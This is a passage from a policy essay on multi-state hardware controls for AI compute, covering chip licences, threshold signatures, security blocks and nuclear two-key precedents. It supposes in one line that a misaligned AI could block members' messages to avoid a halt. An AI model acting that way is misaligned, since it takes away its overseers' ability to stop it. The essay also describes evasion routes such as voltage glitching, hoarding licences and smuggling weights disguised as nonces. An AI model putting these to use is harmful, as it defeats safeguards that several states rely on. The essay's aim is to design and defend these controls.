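The quickest option is a firmware update. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes one for chips that a buyer might smuggle or misuse. In this design, a licence is a small file containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. The paper's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, or about six days on a chip that runs at 1.8 billion cycles per second. The chip accepts a licence only if the licence number is higher than any it has used before. It then counts down the cycles, and at zero it stops and checks for the next licence.

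This requires a chip that runs only firmware signed by its manufacturer, blocks rollback to older versions, and has some memory that the owner can't easily rewrite. Nvidia's public description of the H100 implies that it has all three. Petrie couldn't tell how much of the secure memory is free. If it is only tens or hundreds of bits, the chip could record only a limited number of licences in its lifetime. He estimated in 2024 that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version would take six months, with deployment within a year at best.

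Requiring several signatures would be fairly easy. Petrie suggests that several regulators, or two thirds of an approved group, could sign each licence, so that a thief with one key could not issue a licence. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* sets out a similar check for firmware updates in a few dozen lines of pseudocode. The processor skips unknown and duplicate signers, counts the valid signatures and accepts the update once the count reaches the required number.

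The firmware is the weak point. Anyone with the manufacturer's signing key can issue a version without the licence check, so the manufacturer is again an unlisted key holder. Someone with physical access can also try to disturb the chip's voltage while it checks the firmware's signature, which sometimes makes a false signature pass. Petrie argues that physical attacks may need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. Those obstacles may hinder smugglers, but a host state would have the equipment, the chips and plenty of time. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which recommends such licensing as a supplement to export controls, says that firmware measures are "not intended to achieve perfect security".

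A meter that counts cycles also lets the host stockpile licences. The host could switch the chips off for a month, collect four weekly licences and use them after the members have refused a fifth. Petrie proposes issuing new licences only when the chips attest that they have used the old ones. Licences with an expiry date would avoid the problem, but the chip would need a clock that the host can't reset.

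### Thousands of locks on one chip

If a chip checks its licence in only one place, an attacker has to defeat only that check. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, September 2025) proposes spreading thousands of independent "security blocks" across each new chip. Each block controls a small but essential step, such as sending data left or right. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

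When the chip powers on, each block has a usage allowance of zero. The block generates a random 128-bit number (a nonce), which the chip's owner passes to the licence issuer, who signs a licence valid only for that nonce. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its allowance, then subtracts one for each operation it lets through. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops the step it controls, and the chip's calculations go wrong. An old licence can't be reused because the next nonce will be different.

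Petrie estimates that the signature-checking circuitry, which makes up most of a block, needs about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would therefore need about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. The blocks would complicate the chip's layout, but the extra silicon would cost very little.

The chip's designers would build the public key into the wiring, where nobody could replace it after manufacture. Because a public key isn't secret, attacks that extract secret keys, such as TEE.fail, wouldn't help. An attacker would instead have to make thousands of edits to each chip, on circuits too small for most editing tools.

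Petrie designed the blocks mainly against a well-funded group outside government, such as a secret $1 billion project, that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. He treats a state that possesses the chips and attacks them openly as a more ambitious case. In a joint project, that state would be the host. Petrie warns that a state may also have helped design or make the chips, and he suggests auditing the design and taking apart a sample of finished chips to look for hidden changes. If the host were the United States and the chips came from Nvidia, the other members would need to insist on both checks.

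The blocks also do not distinguish between kinds of work. A licence allows a block a certain number of operations, whether the chip is forecasting the weather or training a model to design weapons. Petrie leaves both licences for particular models or workloads and approval by several parties to future research.

### Two billion licences a day

Every block needs its own licence, and this adds up. Petrie assumes two licences per block per day. For the 100,000 chips in the example, with 10,000 blocks each, simple arithmetic gives

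100,000 × 10,000 × 2 ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 23,000 signatures per second

Computers could handle 23,000 requests a second. A FROST signature by six holders takes roughly 4 kilobytes of traffic, so the members would exchange about 90 megabytes per second, which a good internet connection can carry. But no official can consider requests that quickly, so each member would have to keep its key share on a machine that is always online and signs automatically. A member would veto by switching its machine off, and a hacker who got into six of these machines could license anything.

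The outgoing nonces are also a security problem. Petrie puts them at about 10 kilobytes, presumably per chip, but 10,000 nonces of 16 bytes each come to 160 kilobytes. At that size, the cluster would send 32 GB of nonces out of the data centre every day. Because nonces and encrypted weights both look random, a spy who tampered with the outgoing data could replace the nonces with encrypted weights and smuggle out a 2 TB model in about two months.

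Batching could solve both problems. A computer in the data centre builds a Merkle tree, a standard technique, by hashing the nonces in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs until a single 32-byte hash remains. The key holders sign only this hash. Each block receives the signature and the 30 hashes (just under 1 kilobyte) that link its nonce to the top of the tree. One signature then covers all billion blocks for half a day, and officials in six capitals could approve it in person.

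The key holders would no longer see how many nonces they were licensing, so the host could add nonces from chips they didn't know about. To limit this, each block could reject any chain of more than 30 hashes. A tree of that height has room for about 1.07 billion nonces, barely more than the declared chips need. The blocks would also need a hash circuit, but even if it doubled their size, they would take up only 1% of the chip.

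A simpler alternative is for all the blocks on a chip to share one nonce, which would need only 2.3 signatures per second. But the circuit that produced the nonce would again be a single target, which Petrie's design is meant to avoid.

### A permanent key and a changing membership

Threshold signatures work well with a key hardwired into a chip because one public key serves the whole group, even after its membership changes. If designers wired in nine separate keys instead, the group's membership would be fixed for the life of the chip.

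Petrie's main design checks ECDSA signatures, a common type that is awkward for several signers to generate jointly because they have to multiply secret-shared numbers. The Schnorr signatures that FROST produces are easier to generate jointly and need similar circuits, so a joint project would probably choose those.

A key wired into the chip also can't be replaced, so if an expelled member and five others have all kept their old shares, they can still sign licences. The members could use the hardwired key only to certify a temporary signing key, but a block without lasting memory couldn't detect that they had since withdrawn the certificate. Petrie proposes different keys for different batches of chips, to limit the damage from a theft. A project could similarly give each new batch a key that only the current members have ever held, but older chips would keep their existing keys until they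 wore out or became obsolete.

The members also couldn't replace the key if a quantum computer broke it. Petrie suggests mixing in blocks that work differently. Some could share a secret key with the licence issuer and use AES, a standard encryption method that should withstand quantum computers. This would suit a single regulator better than a group of rivals, because the group would have to let somebody hold a billion secret keys or run AES under multi-party computation for every licence.

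Another type of block uses no cryptography. It stores 10,000 secret bits, and each monthly licence must include 50 that the block has picked at random. The members could split the bits with Shamir's scheme and recover only the ones they needed, so this kind of password might be the best backup for a shared veto. However, whoever programmed the chips would see all the bits, which is the same problem as having a dealer who knows the whole secret.

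### A second processor in a sealed box

A security block handles one small step and cannot observe the whole computation. FlexHEG instead assigns enforcement to a single guarantee processor. In the version that *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* calls an interlock, this processor sits on the only path between the AI chip and the rest of the data centre. It can read incoming code and data, track how much computation is done, and block anything that lacks a licence.

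It could also enforce the list of chips in the developer's declaration. Before a run, the chips would submit a plan showing which chips send data to which. The approving body would return a certificate and the public keys of the permitted partners. Each guarantee processor would then encrypt its outgoing data so that only those partners could read it. The same paper roughly estimates that encrypting the traffic over an H100's fast links to neighbouring GPUs would take computation equal to about 3% of the chip's capacity.

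The quickest option is to put a guarantee processor on the network card, which other companies can supply without redesigning the AI chip. It would then monitor data that passes between servers, but not everything that happens inside a server.

Sensors in the sealed enclosure, such as a fine conductive mesh in the walls, detect attempts to open it. Evidence of tampering alone wouldn't stop an intruder from bypassing the veto, so the chip would have to destroy itself before the intruder reaches the lock. It could do this with capacitors that apply a damaging voltage to the circuits, with thousands of tiny fuses, or with nanothermite, a material that burns very hot. The enclosure also has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat from a B200, and the sensors need a battery in case the host cuts the power.

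Four small cryptographic devices, from IBM and Private Machines, have the highest rating for physical security under the US standard FIPS 140. Nobody has publicly broken them, though researchers did break an older IBM model. But *Technical Options* judges that states can probably get into today's best enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. That cost would determine whether the lock was worth attacking for a host with 100,000 chips.

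A guarantee processor can accept new rules, unlike hardwired blocks. A signed update could add or remove a member or change the threshold, so the rules for approving updates matter as much as those for approving runs.

| | Firmware licensing | Security blocks | FlexHEG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where the check happens | Security hardware already on the chip | Thousands of circuits across a new chip | A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure |
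| What it counts | Clock cycles | Operations that each block lets through | Operations across the whole cluster |
| Who can change the public key | The chip's manufacturer | Nobody | The parties that approve updates |
| Can it tell one run from another? | No | No | In principle |
| Main obstacle against a host | Physical attacks on the firmware check | Hidden changes during design or manufacture | Building an enclosure that a state can't open |

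### What counts as one run?

If the members limit each run to 10²⁶ operations, the host can stop at the limit, save the weights and load them as the starting point of a "new" run. Ten such runs total 10²⁷ operations. The host could also divide one large run among several clusters and present the parts as separate projects. Counting the operations on each chip would not detect either method.

*Technical Options* therefore proposes attaching the operation count to the data. Each guarantee processor starts with a new session number and a count of zero. Whenever its chip sends data to another chip, the processor attaches a log of every chip that could have contributed to that data and how many operations each had done. The receiver adds any chips missing from its own log and keeps the higher count for any chip that appears in both.

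Keeping a separate entry for each chip prevents double counting. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a single running total, B's total would be 3,000, and A would add its own 2,000 again to get 5,000. With separate entries, A's log contains 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. Each entry takes 28 bytes, so a log for a million chips is about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes the chips already exchange.

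The log would be lost if the host stored the weights outside the system and brought them back as ordinary data. FlexHEG would therefore treat all outside data as suspect and delay it unless an auditor confirmed where it came from. With a three-month wait before each restart, ten restarts would take at least 30 months. A wait of a few seconds might be enough to stop clusters from secretly working together, because they would need to exchange results constantly.

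These rules would be a nuisance for honest developers, who bring in new text, code and user questions every day. The proposal would let small amounts in without an explanation or much delay, but record the total so that they couldn't build up into a large amount.

The totals are accurate only if each chip counts correctly, which the proposal assumes. The H100 already has counters for operations and data transfers, but Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a meter that must withstand a hostile owner, because their makers designed them for finding faults and software can reach them through the firmware.

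Petrie and colleagues also describe a gap that no log would close. Some models consist of several networks, or experts, each handling certain kinds of question. A host could train each expert as a separate small run, with no data passing between them, and combine them afterward on other chips. Petrie and colleagues expect the result to be weaker than a single large model, and suggest that members could set the limits lower to account for this method.

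### Fine-tuning and everyday use

Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, needs so little computation that a limit on each run's size would never catch it. But the log also counts the original model's operations toward the fine-tuned model's total, so if anything above 10²⁶ operations needs a licence, any change to a model already above that limit needs one too.

The same applies to distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a large model's answers. The answers carry the large model's count, and the small model inherits it, but only if the answers stay on sealed chips. Answers that have gone out to users and come back as ordinary text no longer carry the count.

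The log would be less useful for distinguishing training from everyday use. Every answer from a large model would carry a count of more than 10²⁶, even when no training is happening. Both consist mostly of matrix multiplications, and a host could claim that 80% of its chips were answering questions when all of them were in fact training.

Software can often identify AI training from a cluster's power use, network traffic and memory use. Ansari cites classifiers that did so with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but says nobody has systematically tested them against an operator who disguises the work. Reinforcement learning is even harder to identify. The model generates many answers and the developer then trains it on their scores, so much of a training run can consist of the same work as answering users.

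The members could avoid this guesswork by approving programs instead of classifying them. They would sign a particular model and the program that runs it, and the chips would require a fresh licence for everything else. Petrie and colleagues suggest a similar safeguard for chip owners, in which signed workloads remain permitted after a licence lapses. A joint project that adopted this rule would keep its veto over training but give up its veto over the use of the signed model.

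The guarantee processor would then have to confirm that the AI chip was running the approved program. It could do this by repeating a random sample of the chip's calculations. *Technical Options* suggests a processor powerful enough to recheck one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell chip, or about 0.5% of the work. If the host falsified 1,000 calculations, the chance that random checks at that rate would miss all of them is about 0.5%.

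This shows whether the chip did the declared calculations, but someone still has to work out what those calculations do as a whole. Describing the work would take about 10 kilobytes per chip per second. For 100,000 chips over three months, that is nearly 8 million gigabytes, far too much for any one device to examine. The chips would have to summarise their own records as they ran, and *Technical Options* says that checking such records automatically needs significant research. It estimates four person-years of work for basic checks, such as the number of operations, and at least ten to explore more sophisticated ones.

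Even if chips counted computation perfectly, they would need a suitable limit to enforce. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) points out that better training methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability, so any fixed limit goes out of date. It proposes an expert panel that meets regularly to revise the limit. In a joint project, the members would have to agree on each revision, and a host that preferred the old limit could try to delay the new one.

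### How soon could it exist?

The "speculative" rating from Ansari applies to the whole system, and he rated the separate parts higher.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
| --- | --- |
| Telling training from other work | Deployable with cooperative operators; near-term against evasion |
| Licences on existing attestation hardware | Near-term; needs research to withstand a state |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research and development |
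| FlexHEG records of training | Needs research and development |
| Embedded off-switches | Needs research and development |
| Cryptographic control of training by several parties | Speculative |

On his scale, "needs research and development" means that a mechanism is plausible but has no working prototype, while "speculative" means that a concept has no clear route to implementation. The lowest rating seems fair for the complete system, in which a chip held by a hostile state has to recognise one particular run and stop it, but too harsh for the signature check itself, which is ordinary cryptography. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who want such controls soon, also concede that not all mechanisms involving hardware changes are ready to deploy.

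Some parts of such a system exist. O'Gara and colleagues point to Intel On Demand, a service that sells licences to unlock features on processors customers already own. *Technical Options* mentions an early FlexHEG prototype that measures a chip's power use. But Intel alone issues its licences, and measuring power doesn't stop a run. O'Gara and colleagues list two of the main requirements for a joint project as open questions: how to check licences across hundreds of thousands of chips, and how several parties could issue them together.

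Estimates of the time needed are long but broadly consistent. Ansari cites 18 months to four years of development by leading chip companies, plus four years for the chips to become sufficiently widespread. Work begun when he wrote, in April 2026, would finish between late 2031 and early 2034. *Technical Options*, published a year earlier, estimates 3.7 to 7.9 years for guarantee processors built into AI chips. Designing the new chips would take one to four years of that, and replacing older chips in the most advanced work would take the rest. Adding a FlexHEG to existing hardware could take two to four years if it proved straightforward.

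A joint project might move faster because it needs locks only in its own data centres and doesn't have to wait for the rest of the world to replace its chips. Unlocked chips elsewhere would still offer a way around the veto. The project could start with firmware licences. Petrie notes that these could use the same format as later hardware licences, so the members could practise issuing and refusing them years before they had chips that might withstand attacks by the host.

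## How many key holders must agree, and what happens when they do not?

The members must decide how many signatures a licence needs before they can issue one. With n key holders and a threshold of k, anyone who controls k keys can defeat the lock, and n−k+1 refusals stop the project. Raising k makes the lock harder to defeat but lets a smaller group stop the project.

### The cost of one more signature

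Suppose a project has nine key holders. Each has a 10% chance of being compromised, because a spy has copied its key, a hacker controls its signing machine, or its government has secretly sided with the host. Each also has a separate 10% chance of being absent when a request arrives. If all these events are independent, the chance that exactly j holders are compromised is

C(9, j) × 0.1ʲ × 0.9⁹⁻ʲ

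where C(9, j) is the number of ways to choose j holders out of nine. For six holders, this is 84 × 0.000001 × 0.729, or about 0.00006, and the chances for seven, eight and nine add very little. The same formula gives the chance of a given number of absences.

| Threshold | Compromised holders needed to defeat the lock | Chance | Absences needed to block a request | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
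| 5-of-9 | 5 | 0.0009 | 5 | 0.0009 |
| 6-of-9 | 6 | 0.00006 | 4 | 0.008 |
| 7-of-9 | 7 | 0.000003 | 3 | 0.05 |
| 9-of-9 | 9 | 0.000000001 | 1 | 0.61 |

Requiring six signatures instead of five makes a successful attack about 14 times less likely and a blocked request about nine times more likely. If all nine key holders must sign, most requests fail because somebody is away.

A three-month training run with weekly licences needs 13 approvals. If five of nine key holders must agree, there is about a 1% chance that absences block at least one approval. If six must agree, the chance is about 10%. If all nine must agree, only about four runs in a million would finish without interruption.

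Giving the holders more time to answer solves most of this. If a request stays open for three days, and a holder's absence on one day says nothing about the next, the chance that a holder is absent on all three is 0.001. A request that needs unanimous approval would then fail 0.9% of the time instead of 61%. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to leave time to restore a broken connection, use a satellite link or carry the data by hand. Ordinary absences are therefore a weak reason to choose a low threshold. However, a war or a change of government could keep a holder away for longer, and extra time doesn't help if a holder intends to refuse.

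A holder who loses their key share is in effect permanently absent. If four holders lose their shares under a 6-of-9 rule, the remaining five cannot sign, and chips with the matching public key in their wiring become useless once their licences expire. Under 9-of-9, losing one share has the same effect. Petrie recommends keeping several encrypted backups in different places, though each backup is another copy that could be stolen.

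Adding holders can reduce the risks of both compromise and blockage. With 15 holders and a threshold of eight, the probability of each is about 0.00003, compared with 0.0009 under 5-of-9. But this works only if the new holders are as reliable as the old ones and fail independently of them.

### Allies and shared weaknesses

It is doubtful that key holders would be compromised independently if they are states. Suppose there is a 1% chance that one event, such as the discovery of a flaw in a signing device they all use, compromises six holders together. The chance of defeating a 6-of-9 lock then rises from 0.00006 to about 0.01, more than 150 times as high. Almost all of that risk comes from the one event, so raising the threshold from five to six would barely reduce it.

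Designers of cryptocurrency systems have the same problem. Some networks built on the Ethereum blockchain have a security council, a group of key holders who can override the network's automatic rules. According to Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin modelled these councils by assuming that each member has an independent 10% chance of failure. He also warned that collusion, or one hack that works on several members, makes the councils less safe than in the model. *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* (Buterin, 2025) describes a standard that considers who the members are. At least six of eight members must agree to an override, and at least three of the eight must come from outside the main organisation, which is enough to block one.

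A joint project could similarly require that there always be enough members outside the host's alliance to block a decryption. With a 6-of-9 threshold, that means four members. In Forethought's plan, the five English-speaking founders belong to the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance. The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) could block a decryption only if all of them refused.

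If the Five Eyes acted together, the United States would need one more signature. If each of the other four had a 10% chance of giving in, the chance that at least one did would be 34%. All four also rely on the United States for their defence, so 10% may be too low in a crisis where it pressed them hard.

### Votes and keys in Forethought's plan

Under Forethought's proposal, the United States has 52% of the votes but only one of nine key shares. The other founders hold 15% of the equity between them. Countries that agree to stop training frontier models share 10%, and non-founding members can buy the remaining 23%.

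The United States could therefore win any ordinary vote alone, but it would have no more power over decryption than New Zealand. Any six of the other founders could decrypt the weights without it. Those six would also have machines to run the model on, because half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States. If the eight smaller founders had equal stakes, any four of them could block decryption even if the holders of over 90% of the votes wanted it.

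The plan contains two different rules for major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights. Under the rule in the main text, these decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States can block them because everyone else combined has only 48% of the votes, but it needs the support of five other founders to pass them.

The draft treaty in the appendix requires only two thirds of the vote share to pass an amendment. The United States, with 52%, would need another 14.7 percentage points, which it could get from countries outside the founding group even if all eight other founders objected. It might also be able to amend the treaty alone. Companies can buy equity but cannot vote, so if they bought the whole 23% and their shares were not counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, which is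 just over two thirds.

Under the draft, the project could lawfully decide to deploy a model that four founders refused to decrypt. The treaty would need to specify whether a key holder may refuse to sign after losing a vote. If the holder must sign, its share protects against a host that ignores the vote, but does not let the holder block a decision that the vote approved.

The members could follow the main text's rule more closely by encrypting the file key twice. One layer would need a private key held by the United States, and the other would need any five of the other eight founders. The United States could then block decryption alone, as could any four of the others together. The United States would accept this more easily than nine equal shares, but it would also be able to lock its partners out of a model they had helped to pay for.

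### Unanimous approval or counted votes

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Onni Aarne and James Petrie ask who should control the rules inside FlexHEG chips. They are writing about rival states, but a joint project would face much the same choices.

In the basic design, a small set of approvers, probably major states or blocs, must all sign any change to the rules. Each set of rules expires after a fixed period, such as three months. If the approvers can't all agree on new rules, a smaller number of them, perhaps a majority, can extend the existing ones.

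Unanimity makes it difficult for any group to use the rules for its own political ends. But it also lets the approver least worried about a risk decide whether everyone is protected from it. Adding approvers is likely to bring in someone even less worried, and will make agreement slower. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could act together as one approver, which would give them a stake without adding many vetoes.

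For licences, unanimity has the opposite effect. If a training run is forbidden until every member signs, the most cautious member sets the standard. A project that requires unanimity for both new runs and new restrictions could therefore be very strict about starting runs and very lax about activities that are allowed until members restrict them.

The main alternative is a k-of-n vote, in which a change needs k of the n votes. States may have different numbers of votes, and large companies might negotiate for some. A state needs n−k+1 votes to block a change alone. (Aarne and Petrie write n−k, but that leaves the others with exactly the k votes they need.) A major state with fewer votes than this would be vulnerable to rules that slowed down the type of chip it used, perhaps to force it to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to demand to be approvers.

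They also see a case for letting a supermajority overrule a single state, since this could stop that state from becoming too powerful. States might agree to such a rule if they didn't know which of them it would be used against, but in Forethought's project it would clearly be aimed at the United States.

### Deadlocks and double signatures

Expiry dates ensure that everyone installs the latest rules. If updates were optional, one state could wait until all the others had accepted a restriction and then stay exempt from it. Aarne and Petrie suggest lifetimes of about a month at first, so members can fix early bugs quickly, and longer ones once the software is stable.

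But if negotiations fail before the rules expire, every chip locks down. Any approver could therefore extract concessions by refusing to sign, particularly one that had already found a way to free its own chips. Letting a single signature extend the old rules would remove this leverage.

But easy extensions create a different problem. All the approvers might sign stricter rules in response to a new danger, and one of them might then secretly extend the old rules for some of its own data centres. The chips there could not detect that newer rules existed.

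Requiring a majority for extensions makes this harder, but with only three approvers, two could still refuse to extend and make demands of the third. Chips could also report which rules they were using and block any return to an earlier version. A state might respond by claiming that some chips were lost in transit and running them in a secret data centre. A third option is to keep each approver's key inside a guarantee processor that numbers every signature and cannot approve two conflicting sets of rules. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

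The threshold determines how many holders would have to cheat, by signing two conflicting sets of rules, for both sets to be valid. Under 6-of-9, at least three would have to, because any two groups of six out of nine have at least 6 + 6 − 9 = 3 members in common. Under 5-of-9, one is enough. Under 4-of-9, two separate groups could approve conflicting rules without anybody signing twice, which is a good reason to keep the threshold above half.

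### Baselines and ratchets

When its rules expire, a chip could fall back on a baseline instead of becoming useless. The baseline would be a limited set of uses that the members have permanently agreed to allow, such as work on small clusters or approved models. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. A baseline would make deadlocks less damaging and might make majority voting more acceptable, since a state that disliked the new rules could keep using the baseline. Aarne and Petrie still doubt that a major state would accept being shut out of the most advanced AI research indefinitely.

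A baseline is hard to get right because the members can't force anyone to update it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that a generous baseline would leave little to govern, while a very strict one would be almost the same as having none. Security flaws would remain until users agreed to fix them. Petrie and colleagues add that approving a model irrevocably is risky because people may not understand how dangerous it is until long after its release.

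The members could also try to restrict future rules, for instance by banning any that disadvantage a particular state, but nobody knows how to define "disadvantage" precisely enough for a chip to check. A requirement that rules only become more permissive is easier to specify. Making updates optional would have nearly the same effect, because users would install only the ones that gave them more freedom.

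Aarne and Petrie imagine that after a serious AI accident, states would forbid all large computations on new chips, then allow particular types as they learned which were safe. The chips would go first to data centres that ran approved models, and research would move onto them after a pause. The rules could only be loosened, so the states couldn't restrict small computations if better algorithms later made those dangerous too.

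For a joint project, a ratchet also conflicts with requiring members to keep renewing their consent, because a member that agreed once could never withdraw its consent. It seems suitable only for uses that the members would be willing to put in a permanent baseline.

### The case for letting one member stop everything

Aarne and Petrie also consider accepting deadlock instead of trying to prevent it. If advanced AI could endanger all of humanity, they argue, it may be reasonable to require the consent of every major stakeholder before development continues. This would be more practical if research and services ran on separate chips, because a veto could then halt research while services continued under a baseline.

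They don't expect states to use such a veto regularly. Its main purpose would be to give a lagging state enough leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology.

A member that stops a joint project also loses its own share of the benefits, which should discourage frivolous refusals. But in Forethought's plan, the United States owns 52% and the eight smaller founders own less than 2% each on average. A small member would therefore have little to lose and could more easily threaten to stop the project.

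If this happened often, the host might prefer to leave. Aarne and Petrie model a similar choice between two rival blocs that have agreed to restrain their AI development. Breaking the agreement pays if

W × (1 − p) × q > 1

where W is the value of winning an AI race compared with keeping the agreement, p is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and q is the chance that the first side to break away wins if it does not. With W = 1.5 and p = 10%, a state would gain by breaking away only if q were above 74%. If repeated deadlocks reduced the agreement's value to that state from 1 to 0.8, it would need only 59%. The model also treats losing the race as no better than a catastrophe, so real states may be more tempted to defect than these figures suggest.

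### What silence should mean

A chip cannot distinguish a key holder that refuses to sign from one that is asleep, because no signature arrives in either case. The members have to decide beforehand what the chip should do when a signature is missing.

The case for stopping is that a host, or a misaligned AI with access to the network, could otherwise block the other members' messages and carry on. Stopping is also easier to reverse than releasing a dangerous model, since developers regularly save the partly trained weights and can resume from them later. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, leaving 100,000 chips idle would cost about $5 million a day, which is small for a project that may cost hundreds of billions.

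Continuing makes more sense for services that people rely on. If hospitals, power grids or air defences used the model, four refusals under a 6-of-9 threshold, or a hacker who disabled four signing systems, could shut them all down at once. Most missing signatures would probably come from technical faults or slow officials, but under an automatic shutdown they would count as objections. Petrie suggests storing spare licences on each chip to avoid needless interruptions. These would let work continue for a limited time, but would delay a real veto by the same amount.

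The chips could instead switch to limited use. O'Gara and colleagues include this option in their licensing system, and Ansari describes a scheme in which a chip falls to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. A cluster of 100,000 chips would then do the work of 1,000, and a three-month training run would take 25 years. But the equivalent of 1,000 chips is more than enough to fine-tune a model or use it for something dangerous.

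Limiting the chips to approved models after a licence lapses would be better than slowing them down. A refusal to renew the licence would then harm the public less, so a blocking group would have less bargaining power, though it would have no veto over everyday use of those models.

If a project's members fear its host, the most sensible combination is probably to stop training and keep a short list of approved services running. Work should continue without renewed consent only if the members would be willing to let the host do it alone. These arrangements still need a lot of engineering. Ansari notes that schemes requiring several countries to agree before anyone can disable a chip exist only as concepts, not as detailed designs.

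### Separate thresholds for separate decisions

A project can use different thresholds for different decisions. *Technical Options* suggests a supermajority for changes to the whole system and a smaller majority for adjustments within an agreed range. Starting a run, continuing it and decrypting the result should also have different thresholds, because mistakes in these decisions have different consequences.

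Decryption should be the hardest action to approve, because a readable copy of the weights may last forever, while a mistaken refusal causes delay. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe "model locking", in which chips encrypt the weights during training. Developers can train and test the model, but can't deploy it elsewhere without a key from an oversight body. A joint project could similarly let five members approve an experiment but require eight to release the resulting weights. As Al Ramiah and colleagues point out, locking doesn't prevent misuse inside the secure environment.

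The number of signatures needed to renew a run's licence also determines how many members can stop the run, because they stop it by refusing to renew. If renewal needs six of nine signatures, any four members can stop the run. To let any three stop it, the project has to require seven signatures.

Renewing a run should require at least as many members to agree as starting it, even though a long run needs many renewals and the project has already spent money on it. Members learn most about a model during training, and those who discover something alarming halfway through should have at least as much power to stop the run as they had before it began. Longer deadlines are a better way to handle absences than a lower threshold.

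The project could also have a stop order that needs only two signatures. This would be useful in an accident, when the host wants to cooperate and nobody wants to wait for a licence to expire, but a hostile host would block it.

| Decision | Possible threshold | Members who can prevent it | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start a one-week trial run | 5-of-9 | 5 | The licence soon expires |
| Continue the run | 7-of-9 | 3 | Tests during training may reveal new dangers |
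| Release readable weights | 8-of-9 | 2 | Nobody can recall a copy |
| Change the thresholds or key holders | 8-of-9 | 2 | A smaller group could otherwise weaken every other rule |

With threshold signatures, each of these thresholds needs its own key, because a single signature doesn't show how many holders took part. The chips would store a separate public key for each type of permission and accept only the matching signature.

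The last row prevents a smaller group from lowering the other thresholds. If five members could change the thresholds, they could lower the one for decryption to five and then decrypt the model. Forethought's draft treaty allows amendments with two thirds of the votes, but chips that followed the table would keep enforcing the old thresholds until eight founders had signed the change.

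## What has experience with shared keys shown?

Nobody has tested these thresholds on an AI project. The closest experience comes from American nuclear weapons in allied countries, the ceremonies that protect the internet's domain name system, and a theft from a cryptocurrency exchange. The controls in these cases look much alike on paper, but how well they worked depended heavily on what they guarded, how often people had to use them and who could step in when they failed.

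### Two keys for one missile

Between 1958 and 1963, the United States stationed 60 Thor nuclear missiles in England. The Royal Air Force operated the missiles, while American officers had custody of the warheads. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) reports that a launch needed one officer from each air force, each with a separate physical key. The British key started the launch sequence and the American key armed the warhead. The two officers took orders from separate chains of command, so each government could physically block a launch.

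The British veto was stronger than the American one. Only one American took part in a launch, so Twigge and Scott find it "virtually inconceivable" that the United States could have fired a Thor without British consent. They are less sure that Britain could not have fired one without American consent. In 1960 an RAF officer accidentally armed a missile by leaning on the American keyway, and the US Air Force and the manufacturer had to correct the fault in every missile. Another launch officer recalled that finding ways around the dual keys was "a game we all played", apparently to expose weaknesses rather than use them.

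As the host, Britain had a veto that rested as much on its crews as on its key. The host of an AI project would have the same advantage, because little in its data centre would run without its engineers and electricity. The other members would be in the position of the lone American officer, holding a key but with only a few colleagues in a building staffed by the host.

The American veto had been stronger in the original plan, which kept the warheads stored away from the missiles. But preparing a missile for launch would have taken 24 hours if the warheads were stored at the main bases, or 57 hours if they were all at one airfield, compared with 15 minutes if they were already fitted. British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, so in May 1960 the two countries decided to fit the warheads permanently. From then on, the United States held a key instead of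 keeping the warheads separate from the missiles.

American officials who questioned the two-key system argued mainly about legal custody, which the United States was supposed to keep. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, wrote to the Secretary of State that an ally with the other key could claim exclusive custody just as well as the United States could. Writing for the committee's staff in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*, Ramey concluded that the United States had joint custody at most. The Defense Department had assured Congress in 1958 that it would keep warheads and missiles apart, and it did not officially tell the committee about the two-key system until the committee asked.

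Officials in Washington found it harder to judge whether the system would survive an attempted seizure. A State Department paper of February 1961 said that the Defense Department had only just supplied the technical details, and that NATO's commander in Europe had objected to an American inspection of the bases. The paper called it "virtually impossible" to assess such an arrangement without seeing the equipment. It also warned that the armed forces would keep pressing for faster readiness, and that controls might erode unless civilians visited regularly. An AI project racing rivals would face similar pressure, for example to issue longer licences or store spare ones on the chips.

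### Coded locks on weapons in allied hands

Permissive action links (PALs) are the closest precedent for locking equipment in another country's territory. Kennedy was so worried about American nuclear weapons in Europe that he halted further deliveries until plans for the locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. One stated purpose of the locks was to prevent "an Ally Seizing a Weapon".

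In June 1962 he ordered locks for all American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands. A memo by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, which accompanies the order in The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), lists four possible objectives, each technically harder than the one before:

1. Stop a single deranged person from using a weapon.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements for American control.
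3. Prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces during a crisis or in combat.
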